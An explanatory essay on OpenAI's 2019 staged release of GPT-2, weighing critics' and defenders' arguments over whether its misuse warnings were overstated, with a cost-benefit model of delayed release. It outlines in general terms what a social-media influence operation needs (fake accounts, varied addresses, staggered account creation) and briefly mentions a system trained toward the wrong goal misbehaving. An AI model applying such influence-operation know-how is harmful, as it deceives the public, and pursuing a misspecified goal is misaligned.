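# GPT-2's staged release and whether OpenAI overestimated its potential for misuse

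## What GPT-2 was and how OpenAI released it

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published only the smallest of the model's four versions that day because it feared that people would use the largest for disinformation, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed about every three months, and the full model came out on 5 November 2019. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" with that last release.

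Holding a model back was unusual at the time, but not unprecedented. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that AI researchers generally shared their trained models freely. In a podcast interview on launch day, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that others had withheld models and code before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new because the company explicitly gave misuse as its reason and announced the decision in a way meant to start a debate.

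The release did start a debate, and people still disagree about whether OpenAI overestimated the danger. Some think the alarm never had a basis. Others think the caution was sound given what anybody knew in February 2019, or that the dangers OpenAI described were real but arrived only with better models. The technology soon became cheap, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at around $20. The debate has lasted partly because Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, went on to help found Anthropic, another developer that warns publicly about its own systems.

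### How a language model works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are words or fragments of words.) Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To generate text, a sampling program draws one word from the model's list of probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For its published samples, OpenAI restricted each draw to the most probable words. With a limit of 40, for example, the program picks from the 40 most probable words. A higher limit gives more varied text.

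The probabilities come from a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. The parameters start with random values. During training, a program takes a stretch of real text, compares the network's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of training text. The parameters' final values are the model's weights.

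The dispute over GPT-2 was about releasing its weights, which are a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and a developer that has published them cannot take them back.

The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller body of text to change the style or subject of its output. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so a propagandist or spammer who has the weights needs only a modest collection of suitable examples.

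### What the model could and could not do

The full version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described it as a directly scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The data consisted of 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality without reading them, the researchers used only pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, where the links had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. The largest sources in the resulting dataset, called WebText, included Blogspot, GitHub, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

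GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but specialists were interested in how much else it could do. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, reports that the model matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a document, without using the 127,000 or more training examples available for that test. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it was right 63% of the time. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%.

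GPT-2 made a larger jump on a second measure from the same test, perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 10 amounts to guessing among ten words. GPT-2 lowered the record on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6, compared with an estimated 1 to 2 for people. But OpenAI conceded that the model was far behind specialised systems on translation and summarisation.

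Outside the field, people paid attention to GPT-2's prose. *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019), published in Fortune, reproduced one of OpenAI's samples. A human wrote the first two sentences, about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 wrote the rest, including the railway line, an email from the Department of Energy to news outlets in Ohio, and two statements from "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary". The sample reads like news agency copy, but the checkable details are wrong. The energy secretary was then Rick Perry, and Research Triangle Park, which the sample assigns to the University of Cincinnati, is in North Carolina.

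OpenAI's researchers admitted in a footnote that they had picked such samples by hand, though they thought them "not too unrepresentative". They said it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), written by a reporter with early access, described the output as often remarkably good but, a lot of the time, "superficially coherent gibberish" or text apparently cribbed from news sites.

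A failure rate of one half limits some kinds of misuse more than others. Someone who wants a single fake article can generate ten and spend a few minutes picking the best. An operation that posts thousands of messages without checking them would also post the failures, such as passages about fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI withheld, and the reason it gave

On 14 February OpenAI published the technical paper, the sampling code for generating text, and the smallest version of the model, which had about 8% as many parameters as the full one. It withheld the training code, the WebText dataset and the weights of the larger versions. Outsiders therefore could not run the full model, and anyone who wanted to train an equivalent had to rebuild the code and dataset from the description in the paper.

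The reason OpenAI gave was "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Further down, the announcement has a slightly different version, in which the worry is that people will use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The researchers named four malicious uses, and added that there might be others they could not yet anticipate:

- writing misleading news articles
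- impersonating other people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked social media posts
- automating the production of spam and phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money)

People already did all four things on this list by hand, but OpenAI argued that text generators, together with recent advances in fake images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to produce fake content and wage disinformation campaigns. Brundage made the same point on launch day when he said that GPT-2 was impressive for its speed as well as its coherence. It produced passable text faster than any human writer could. The announcement also listed expected benefits of such models, including writing assistants, better chatbots and better speech recognition.

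Most people remember a blunter reason, that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in the Independent on 15 February, attributed that judgement to OpenAI, but in paraphrase rather than quotation. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* (2019) said the program had been "deemed too dangerous for public consumption". The phrase "too dangerous to release" appears in none of the posts that OpenAI published about GPT-2 in February, May, August and November 2019. Amanda Askell probably came closest of any of its authors when she said in the launch-day interview with 80,000 Hours, "we don't feel comfortable releasing the model". Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told reporters that the organisation was "not sounding the alarm" yet.

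According to The Next Web, OpenAI later told journalists that it had never meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. It said it had only been unsure that the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought", and it did overstate what OpenAI had said.

Still, the reporters' emphasis reflected OpenAI's own approach to the press. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, with an email that was half about the model and half about the ethics of releasing such models. Clark said on the day of the announcement that most makers of lawn mowers would not lead their press strategy with the news that they had built "a slightly leaky mower", but that OpenAI had more or less done this to see whether it would produce a better discussion. An organisation that refuses to publish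 a model and gives malicious use as the reason can expect readers to conclude that it thinks the model is dangerous. OpenAI most needed readers to notice the uncertainty in its statement, but the headlines left it out.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups had the skill to reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would initially limit how many organisations could publish one and give the field more time to discuss the matter. It hoped to prompt a debate on publication norms like those in biotechnology and computer security. The announcement gave no date by which misuse would begin, no probability that it would happen, and no description of the evidence that would change OpenAI's mind, so it is hard to judge afterwards how accurate the warning was.

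Clark was more definite with reporters. He told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, adding, "I'd give it one or two years". The Week reported him saying that OpenAI might begin to sound the alarm after "two or three more years of progress". By these estimates, the danger would come between early 2020 and early 2022, from systems better than GPT-2.

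Other statements from the same days were about GPT-2 itself. Clark said the team had "quickly discovered" that it could generate malicious-looking content quite easily. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, said that a person with malicious intent could use the system to produce "high-quality fake news". OpenAI was therefore both making a claim about GPT-2 and forecasting what its successors would do, and it did not always distinguish the two. Readers will look for misuse in 2019 if they take the warning to be about GPT-2, or several years later if they take it to be about the technology.

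### From refusal to staged release

People now usually call GPT-2's release a "staged release", meaning that OpenAI published larger versions of the model one after another, with time in between to study the effects. OpenAI announced no such plan in February. It gave no schedule and did not promise to release the larger versions at all, only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

The term "staged release" first appears in an update that OpenAI added to the announcement in May, when it released the second-smallest version. OpenAI said it was adopting two mechanisms, staged release and "partnership-based sharing", under which selected research groups would get the two largest versions early. A commentary from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the same order of events. But OpenAI's November 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts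 of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), describes the February release as though it had been the first step of a plan: "We chose a staged release process, releasing the smallest model in February".

In February, OpenAI announced an open-ended refusal to release the full model. This later became a nine-month delay with safety research between releases, which is easier to defend.

The four versions came out as follows.

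| Version | Parameters as first published | Corrected count | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 124 million | February 2019 |
| Medium | 345 million | 355 million | May 2019 |
| Large | 762 million | 774 million | August 2019 |
| Full | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | November 2019 |

The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI miscounted at first, as it later explained in a note to the published code, so articles from early 2019 tend to give the lower figures and later articles tend to give the higher ones.

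OpenAI gave new reasons at each stage. In May it judged that the medium version carried more risk of misuse than the small one but much less than the full one, and that many groups could already train an equally good model. It also considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size, how much human labour this still took, what misuse it had seen, and how soon others were likely to publish a similar model. Alongside the medium version it released a large collection of text from all four models, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could practise telling synthetic text (text written by a language model) from human writing.

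By August OpenAI had agreements with four partner institutions to study deception, extremist use, bias and detection. It then released the 774-million-parameter version and said it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version gave it reason to reconsider. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November. It acknowledged that larger language models had appeared since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release. It also cited its partners' finding that readers thought the full model's output only marginally more credible than the August version's.

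### Capability, uptake and harm

To ask whether OpenAI overestimated GPT-2's potential for misuse is to ask about several estimates at once, and they can fail separately.

One estimate is of what someone trying to deceive could do with the model. OpenAI claimed that the model's samples felt "close to human quality" and stayed coherent over a page or more, apart from the failures it had listed. Researchers can test this directly by giving people the text and seeing whether they believe it.

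Uptake is how soon and how widely people with bad intentions would start using such a model. Propagandists may not use a program that can write serviceable propaganda, because hired writers are cheap or because the software is awkward to run and its output needs checking. OpenAI revised its view of uptake in 2019. After nine months of watching public forums, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled and less well-funded actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They did not extend this conclusion to governments and sophisticated criminal groups, whose activities they could not observe. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, Clark made a related concession, comparing his 2019 position to that of an investor who may be right about what is coming but has little chance of getting the timing right.

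Harm is the damage people do with the model beyond what they would have done without it. OpenAI's February announcement offered the least evidence on this point. OpenAI argued that fake text was becoming cheaper to produce, but it did not estimate how much more of it there would be, how much would get past the defences of social networks and email providers, or how many readers would act on it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, admired GPT-2 as research but was not worried about its release. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he told MIT Technology Review. "People can easily do it."

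## The case that the alarm was unjustified

Many machine-learning researchers shared Socher's doubts. CSET recalled that a large number criticised OpenAI's decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. Some critics mocked the decision. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes a tweet by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, that he labelled as trolling. He asked whether we should "stop making babies", since every new human could also generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories.

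The critics also made four serious arguments. On the danger itself, they argued that a shortage of text had never held propagandists back and that GPT-2 was only a small advance on models already in public use. Their other two arguments were that withholding the model hurt research and that OpenAI was seeking publicity, both of which could be true even if the model was dangerous.

### Whether text was the bottleneck

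LeCun's joke and Socher's remark both assume that people who want to deceive the public already have plenty to say. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), published eleven days after the announcement, makes this argument most fully. It grants that a model might write perfect text and considers what else a propagandist would need.

A fake news article needs a publisher that readers trust. TechTalks gave the example of a group of Macedonian teenagers whose invented stories caused an outcry after the 2016 US presidential election. Their English was poor, and they stitched most of their stories together from other websites, but their sites looked authentic. A million articles are of little use without such a site, and running one takes only a few writers.

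A propagandist could instead flood a social network with posts, so that its ranking algorithms treat a topic as popular. TechTalks thought this a more genuine threat, but it takes much more than posts:

- thousands of accounts with believable photographs and biographies
- separate internet addresses and devices, so that the posts seem to come from different people
- software that posts in patterns that do not look automated
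- accounts opened over a year or more, because matching creation dates give fake accounts away
- real exchanges with other users

An organisation using GPT-2 for misuse would still need a full crew to run the operation. Cheaper text would lower only one of its costs, and the saving can't exceed the share of the budget spent on writing. If a hypothetical operation spent a tenth of its $100,000 budget on writing, it would still cost $90,000 with free text.

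A reader of the article suggested fake product reviews as a more convincing example of misuse. TechTalks replied that online shops can detect automated behaviour however convincing the reviews sound, and that many genuine reviewers write ungrammatical English anyway.

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argued later in 2019 that even the writing would still take a lot of human work. He had helped build Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, he pointed out that propaganda is useless unless it stays on message, and that a fake article also needs a headline, a date and a list of authors, so people would have to direct the model closely. He concluded that existing generators could not do significant damage, although much larger ones might.

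The bottleneck argument is the critics' best, because in TechTalks' version it holds even if GPT-2 wrote as well as a person. It is mainly a claim about how influence operations work, and researchers could have tested it in February 2019 against the records of past operations. TechTalks instead relied mostly on the Macedonian case and put no figure on any of the costs, so the article did not show how large *s* was.

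For some operations *s* is probably large. Lowe (2019) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that governments already recruited thousands of people to write slanted comments, but replied that a good text generator would let them do more of this and let poorer groups do it too. The costs also affect one another. For example, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed out in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that nearly identical wording gave away fake comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its net neutrality rules. A language model can vary the wording at almost no cost, which makes fake accounts harder to catch.

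The last item on TechTalks' list, conversation with other users, is itself a text-generation task. TechTalks called it perhaps the hardest part, because AI systems at the time could not discuss complicated subjects. A better model might be able to, so the argument is much stronger against GPT-2 than against the technology in general. TechTalks claimed only that nobody could automate fake news on social media "for the time being".

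### Whether GPT-2 was only an ordinary step

Zachary Lipton, an AI researcher who edits the blog Approximately Correct, wrote there in February 2019 that GPT-2 lay "straight down the middle" of mainstream research. In the previous year, other groups had released ELMo and BERT, large networks that researchers trained on text and then adapted to other tasks. OpenAI had applied tools that were standard by then to a new dataset. Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" and thought any of dozens of equally strong laboratories might have produced them within a month or two.

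Lipton had considered fake text a risk since 2015, when he trained networks to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he objected to OpenAI's apparent belief that its model was special, and asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model if it was not.

Another researcher made a similar point using WikiText-103, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 0.8 lower than the previous record. "So it's dangerous now," the researcher tweeted. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, quotes the tweet as typical of the reaction.

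The figure is correct, but it comes from WikiText-103, a test on which GPT-2 made little progress. Zelikman put GPT-2's score at 17.5 and the previous record, held by Google's Transformer-XL, at 18.3. He added that Transformer-XL had trained specifically on the test's collection of articles, while GPT-2 had not. GPT-2 improved far more on LAMBADA, which he considered a much harder test of whether a model can follow a long passage. However, he found no LAMBADA score for Transformer-XL, so GPT-2's lead over its closest rival may have been smaller than the LAMBADA figures suggest.

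Anyone could check this argument in February 2019, because OpenAI's paper described the method and gave the scores. The critics were right that the method wasn't new, as OpenAI had acknowledged, but an unoriginal model can still let people do something new. Lowe, who had worked on chatbots, remembered searching his own system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. OpenAI's best-known GPT-2 sample was a several-paragraph news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Lowe doubted that a colleague shown it the day before the announcement would have believed a machine wrote it.

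A further problem with the argument is that researchers could call almost any new model incremental, including a dangerous one. As Shevlane points out, AI research usually advances in small steps, so it is hard to single out one paper or model as the source of a new risk.

### What secrecy cost

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, was among the harshest critics. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports that she called OpenAI's decision "Malicious BS" and said it put academics "at a big disadvantage". Few universities could afford the data and computing power to train such a model. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* covers a discussion in which she argued that secrecy would most harm students and researchers with the fewest resources, and would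 do little to stop malicious groups from reproducing the model.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a broader case for openness in *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked video. He argued that knowing about photo editing protects people from fake photographs, because they trust photographs less readily, while knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew this was possible, whereas society had lived with Photoshop for thirty years with little harm. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what GPT-2 could do, and he thought they would learn more from using the model than from reading a research announcement.

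Zelikman replied that people share what they know about the world mainly in words, so they cannot learn to distrust all text as easily as they learned to distrust photographs. OpenAI's announcement had also done much of what Zhang wanted, because the alarming headlines that other critics complained about made many people aware that computers could now write plausible fake news. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to at least commit to a release date.

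Zhang also worried that if laboratories stopped publishing their models, nobody could catch those that lied about their results. He trusted OpenAI's results but warned that "even if you do not lie, others will". He thought OpenAI had made GPT-2 look better than it was by choosing the best sample and a convenient prompt, since a nonsensical sentence is less noticeable in a story about talking unicorns. For example, the story first implies that the animals have a single horn and then calls them "four-horned".

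Outsiders could check part of this immediately because OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples, and these partly contradicted Zhang. He had linked to the wrong set and, after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, added a correction saying that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". According to Lowe, OpenAI also stated how many attempts each of its chosen samples had taken, which most papers in the field did not do, but it did not state how many prompts it had tried.

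Without the weights, outsiders could not fine-tune the full model on propaganda or measure how much work it took to keep it on message, which were the most important tests of its potential for misuse. OpenAI's announcement contained no rigorous risk assessment either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", and had then prevented independent researchers from assessing the risks themselves.

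EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but it rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet while the software's maker repairs it, and then publishes. No company could repair the public's vulnerability to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

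The staged release hindered research in at least one case. Zellers told Shevlane that when his group asked to study GPT-2, OpenAI offered a demonstration version of one of the smaller models. The group wanted to try a sampling method that would make the text harder to detect, but it could not have the weights or change how the program sampled words, so it built Grover instead.

Lawfare argued in OpenAI's defence that sharing the model with trusted partners had reduced the disadvantage to smaller institutions. But OpenAI named only four partners. A Berkeley doctoral student whom Shevlane interviewed gave a better reply. The student favoured open release because it lets the whole field find out what a model can do, but conceded that if the field finds out that people can misuse the model, "it's too late".

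Most of these complaints are about OpenAI's response to the danger. If they are right, OpenAI's caution may have had too many drawbacks, but OpenAI did not necessarily overestimate what people could do with GPT-2. EFF's complaint is more relevant to whether the alarm was justified, because outsiders have little reason to believe a warning that comes without a risk assessment.

### Danger as publicity

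François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Lowe explained the theory without endorsing it. Under this theory, OpenAI knew that journalists would give more coverage to a dangerous AI system than to a slightly better one, so it withheld the model to produce alarming stories. The stories would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable, and as a non-profit, it could also expect more donations.

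The critics' main evidence was the way OpenAI had handled the press. Journalists had tried the full model under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their stories all appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, knew of no outside researcher who had been given the same access. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he tweeted. Lipton added that OpenAI had done this before, when it got New York Times coverage for the unsurprising finding that a system trained towards the wrong goal will behave in ways its designers dislike.

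All this shows that OpenAI wanted coverage and got it. But embargoes are routine, as The Next Web acknowledged, and a laboratory that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have briefed journalists. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell in February 2019 whether it believed its own warning. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern who knew some of the people involved, found their concern easy to believe but admitted that outsiders had to take OpenAI at its word. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. TechTalks declined to accuse OpenAI of hype because a non-profit had nothing to sell, but that defence weakened later that year, when OpenAI began to move away from non-profit status and raise capital.

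Shevlane's later interviews with OpenAI staff provide some evidence about motives. A senior member of staff recalled people telling him in 2018 not to release GPT-2 before the US midterm elections that November, three months before the public announcement. He also said that OpenAI withheld the model partly as "a symbolic thing", to begin changing how the field published its work. In January 2019, he and his colleagues noticed a Google post that listed generating "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model, and they wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did. The staff had a reputation to protect, but their recollections include an admission that OpenAI was seeking attention, and suggest that the worry about misuse came first.

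By August 2019 some critics were making a milder complaint. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt to design a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His criticism does not depend on whether OpenAI was sincere.

Researchers' suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity is weak evidence that its warning was insincere, and Shevlane's account helps to explain why. A laboratory that warns of a new danger has to say that its model can do something earlier models could not, and it would say the same thing to claim credit for a breakthrough. University researchers already resented the attention that industry laboratories received for their papers, so they would probably have suspected hype whether or not OpenAI was sincere.

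## The case that the caution was sound

OpenAI's defenders conceded much of this criticism. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, agreed that GPT-2 contained no great algorithmic advance, as did Lowe and Zelikman. Of the three, only Zelikman called OpenAI's choice justified. Howard ended his post undecided ("Frankly, I don't know"), and Lowe found it "hard to say" whether GPT-2 deserved so much caution.

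Defenders of the staged release argued mainly that OpenAI should be cautious while nobody knew how dangerous the model was. If withholding the model in February 2019 proved to be a mistake, OpenAI could correct it by publishing the weights later, but it could not take the weights back after releasing them.

### A release that nobody could undo

None of the defenders made this argument in full in 2019. Brundage came closest in the launch-day interview with 80,000 Hours. He listed some lasting features of AI that people could be fairly confident about, including that "once you've trained the system, it's easy to produce copies of it". He said this had implications for decisions like the one OpenAI had just announced.

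A developer could reasonably delay releasing a model even if it thought the model was probably harmless. If OpenAI withheld a harmless model, researchers would lose some months of work with it, and OpenAI could end the delay at any time by releasing the model. But if the model was published and turned out to be harmful, people would have copied the weights to their own machines by the time anyone noticed, and OpenAI could not withdraw them.

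Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that OpenAI was right to test the model's effects "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", even though the effect turned out to be "nothing". He recalled that critics had wanted the full model published at once, when nobody understood what the effects might be. However, OpenAI could not turn off the small version after releasing it in February 2019, or the medium version after May. It could only use what it learned from them to decide what to do with the larger versions it still held.

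Waiting also does harm that cannot be undone. A later release did not help a student who needed the full model for a thesis in spring 2019. OpenAI's restraint also achieves nothing once another group publishes an equivalent model, which Zelikman expected to happen within a few months. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in November that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated groups could rebuild the rest. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for delaying release than for refusing it permanently.

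### Breathing room

Howard tried to estimate how long the delay could last. GPT-2's predecessor had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost around $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. A more patient group could buy about $20,000 worth of equipment and train the model in ten months.

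Howard concluded that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to replicate GPT-2, which gave everyone else "some breathing room". Like OpenAI, he drew a comparison with computer security, where an attack that comes without warning is called a zero-day. He was not sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI". He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but the wider public took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could do.

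Howard's support for a delay carries some weight because he had set out to make the case for release, which he thought nobody had yet made well. His cost estimate also supplied the best argument for release. He thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government stepping up its existing disinformation campaigns, and a price of $100,000 would stop many of the small organisations that might build defences but not a government. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same models to identify and counter disinformation, and he expected a large community to do this better than a few companies. Publishing would bring misuse sooner, but withholding would leave people less able to resist it, and he wrote that both "sound like bad outcomes to me."

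Zelikman was surer of the danger because he was most worried about a different use, astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a cause, for example by posting hundreds of comments under different names. A comment is only a sentence or two long, so it hardly matters that GPT-2 became incoherent over a page. He argued that fake news did not need to be coherent either, since an article only had to repeat roughly what its headline said. Lowe explained that sheer volume could work because people are strongly influenced by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even when the view makes no sense.

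Zelikman also considered how the public might adapt, and disliked all the options. Websites could check every user's identity, but only about 0.1% of Twitter's users were verified at the time, and people would lose their anonymity. Users could listen only to people they already trusted, but that would reinforce echo chambers and make open forums unworkable. They could also write longer posts, which were harder to fake, but this would help only until a better model could imitate them.

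Yet he did not favour a fixed delay. He wrote that he would have supported one if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in any given number of months. This is a real weakness in the argument that a delay would give people time to prepare. EFF made much the same objection to OpenAI's talk of responsible disclosure, since nobody had a specific flaw to fix in the meantime. The clearest example of preparation was research on detecting synthetic text, which OpenAI supported by publishing samples in May.

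### When a delay is worth its cost

The argument can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that publishing the full model at once leads to serious misuse. Let *H* be the harm if it does, counting only the harm that people would not have done without the model. Let *f* be the fraction of that harm that a delay would prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay in lost research and useful applications. A delay is worthwhile if

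p × H × f > C

Dividing both sides by H × f gives the break-even probability, C / (H × f). If the chance of serious misuse is higher than this, the developer should wait.

Delaying the release could have been the right choice for OpenAI even if serious misuse was unlikely. OpenAI published no estimates of the risks and costs, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, which would do $200 million of extra harm, and a delay costing $1 million would prevent a fifth of that harm. The delay would then prevent 0.05 × $200 million × 0.2 = $2 million of harm on average, twice its cost. It would break even if the probability of serious misuse were $1 million / ($200 million × 0.2), or 2.5%.

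The critics in effect disputed every one of the four inputs, and changing any one of them far enough reverses the answer.

| Input changed | Critic whose argument points this way | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $2 million | $1 million |
| Chance of misuse is 1% | Zellers: existing generators could not do significant damage | $0.4 million | $1 million |
| Extra harm is $50 million | TechTalks: writing is only one of a propagandist's costs | $0.5 million | $1 million |
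| Delay prevents 5% of the harm | Lipton: dozens of laboratories could soon match GPT-2 | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Delay costs $3 million | Anandkumar: secrecy hurts students and poorer institutions | $2 million | $3 million |

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the company had acted responsibly but told Zelikman that it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built "wonderful new applications" with GPT-2.

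The fraction *f* is probably the defenders' weakest input, because it depends on what other laboratories do. It also varies with the kind of misuse. By Howard's reasoning, it would be close to zero for a government with $100,000 to spend and higher for a spammer who could download a finished model but not train one.

The calculation so far leaves out what a developer learns between releases. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the developer can fix the problems it notices or take them into account when deciding on the full release.

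To put a value on this in the same example, suppose that if the full model is dangerous, there is an even chance that the smaller versions will reveal it in time. OpenAI could then hold the full model back for longer and prevent 60% of the harm instead of 20%. The extra benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million × 0.4, or another $2 million. The longer delay would be needed in only one case in forty, so its cost is small enough to ignore. The break-even probability halves, from 2.5% to about 1.25%.

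Information has this value only if it can change the decision, and OpenAI left itself free to reconsider the full release. But the even chance of a timely discovery is generous, because a small model may not reveal what a large one can do, and OpenAI could not observe what governments were doing with it. Outsiders may well learn faster when they have the full model, as critics such as Zhang would argue, but by then the developer can no longer act on what they find.

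### Practice for later models

Some defenders thought OpenAI's decision was useful even if GPT-2 was harmless, because researchers needed to practise making such decisions. Lowe expected that machine learning would eventually produce something people could use to do serious harm, and asked whether the field should wait until then to decide how to handle it. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a "safety checklist" for authors to complete before release. He also worried that well-known researchers who made jokes would teach the students who admired them to dismiss the whole subject.

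Zelikman called GPT-2 "a good toy example" because its consequences were real but limited, so researchers could develop expectations and guidelines before they faced a harder case. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, later told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment".

OpenAI's staff had been thinking along these lines for at least a year. In a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, lead author Brundage and academics from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. In its charter, from the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that it was harder to act.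 The senior staff member who called the decision partly symbolic told Shevlane that if OpenAI did not start changing norms now, "when it will seem like a big joke", the field would not be ready in five years, when it mattered.

In the calculation above, the value of practice does not depend on *p*. This makes the decision easier to defend, but it does not show that OpenAI judged GPT-2's dangers correctly. A fire drill can be worthwhile even if the building never burns down, but people expect to be told it is a drill. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment while giving malicious use as the reason.

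### OpenAI's second thoughts in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and Brundage disagreed publicly about why the company had been so cautious. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, all developers could do was practise for the jump, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and preferred "iterative deployment", releasing each system and learning from how people use it before building the next.

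Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had left the company by then. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he replied that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared its lessons at each step. He said none of the caution had been premised on AGI arriving discontinuously. He also recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

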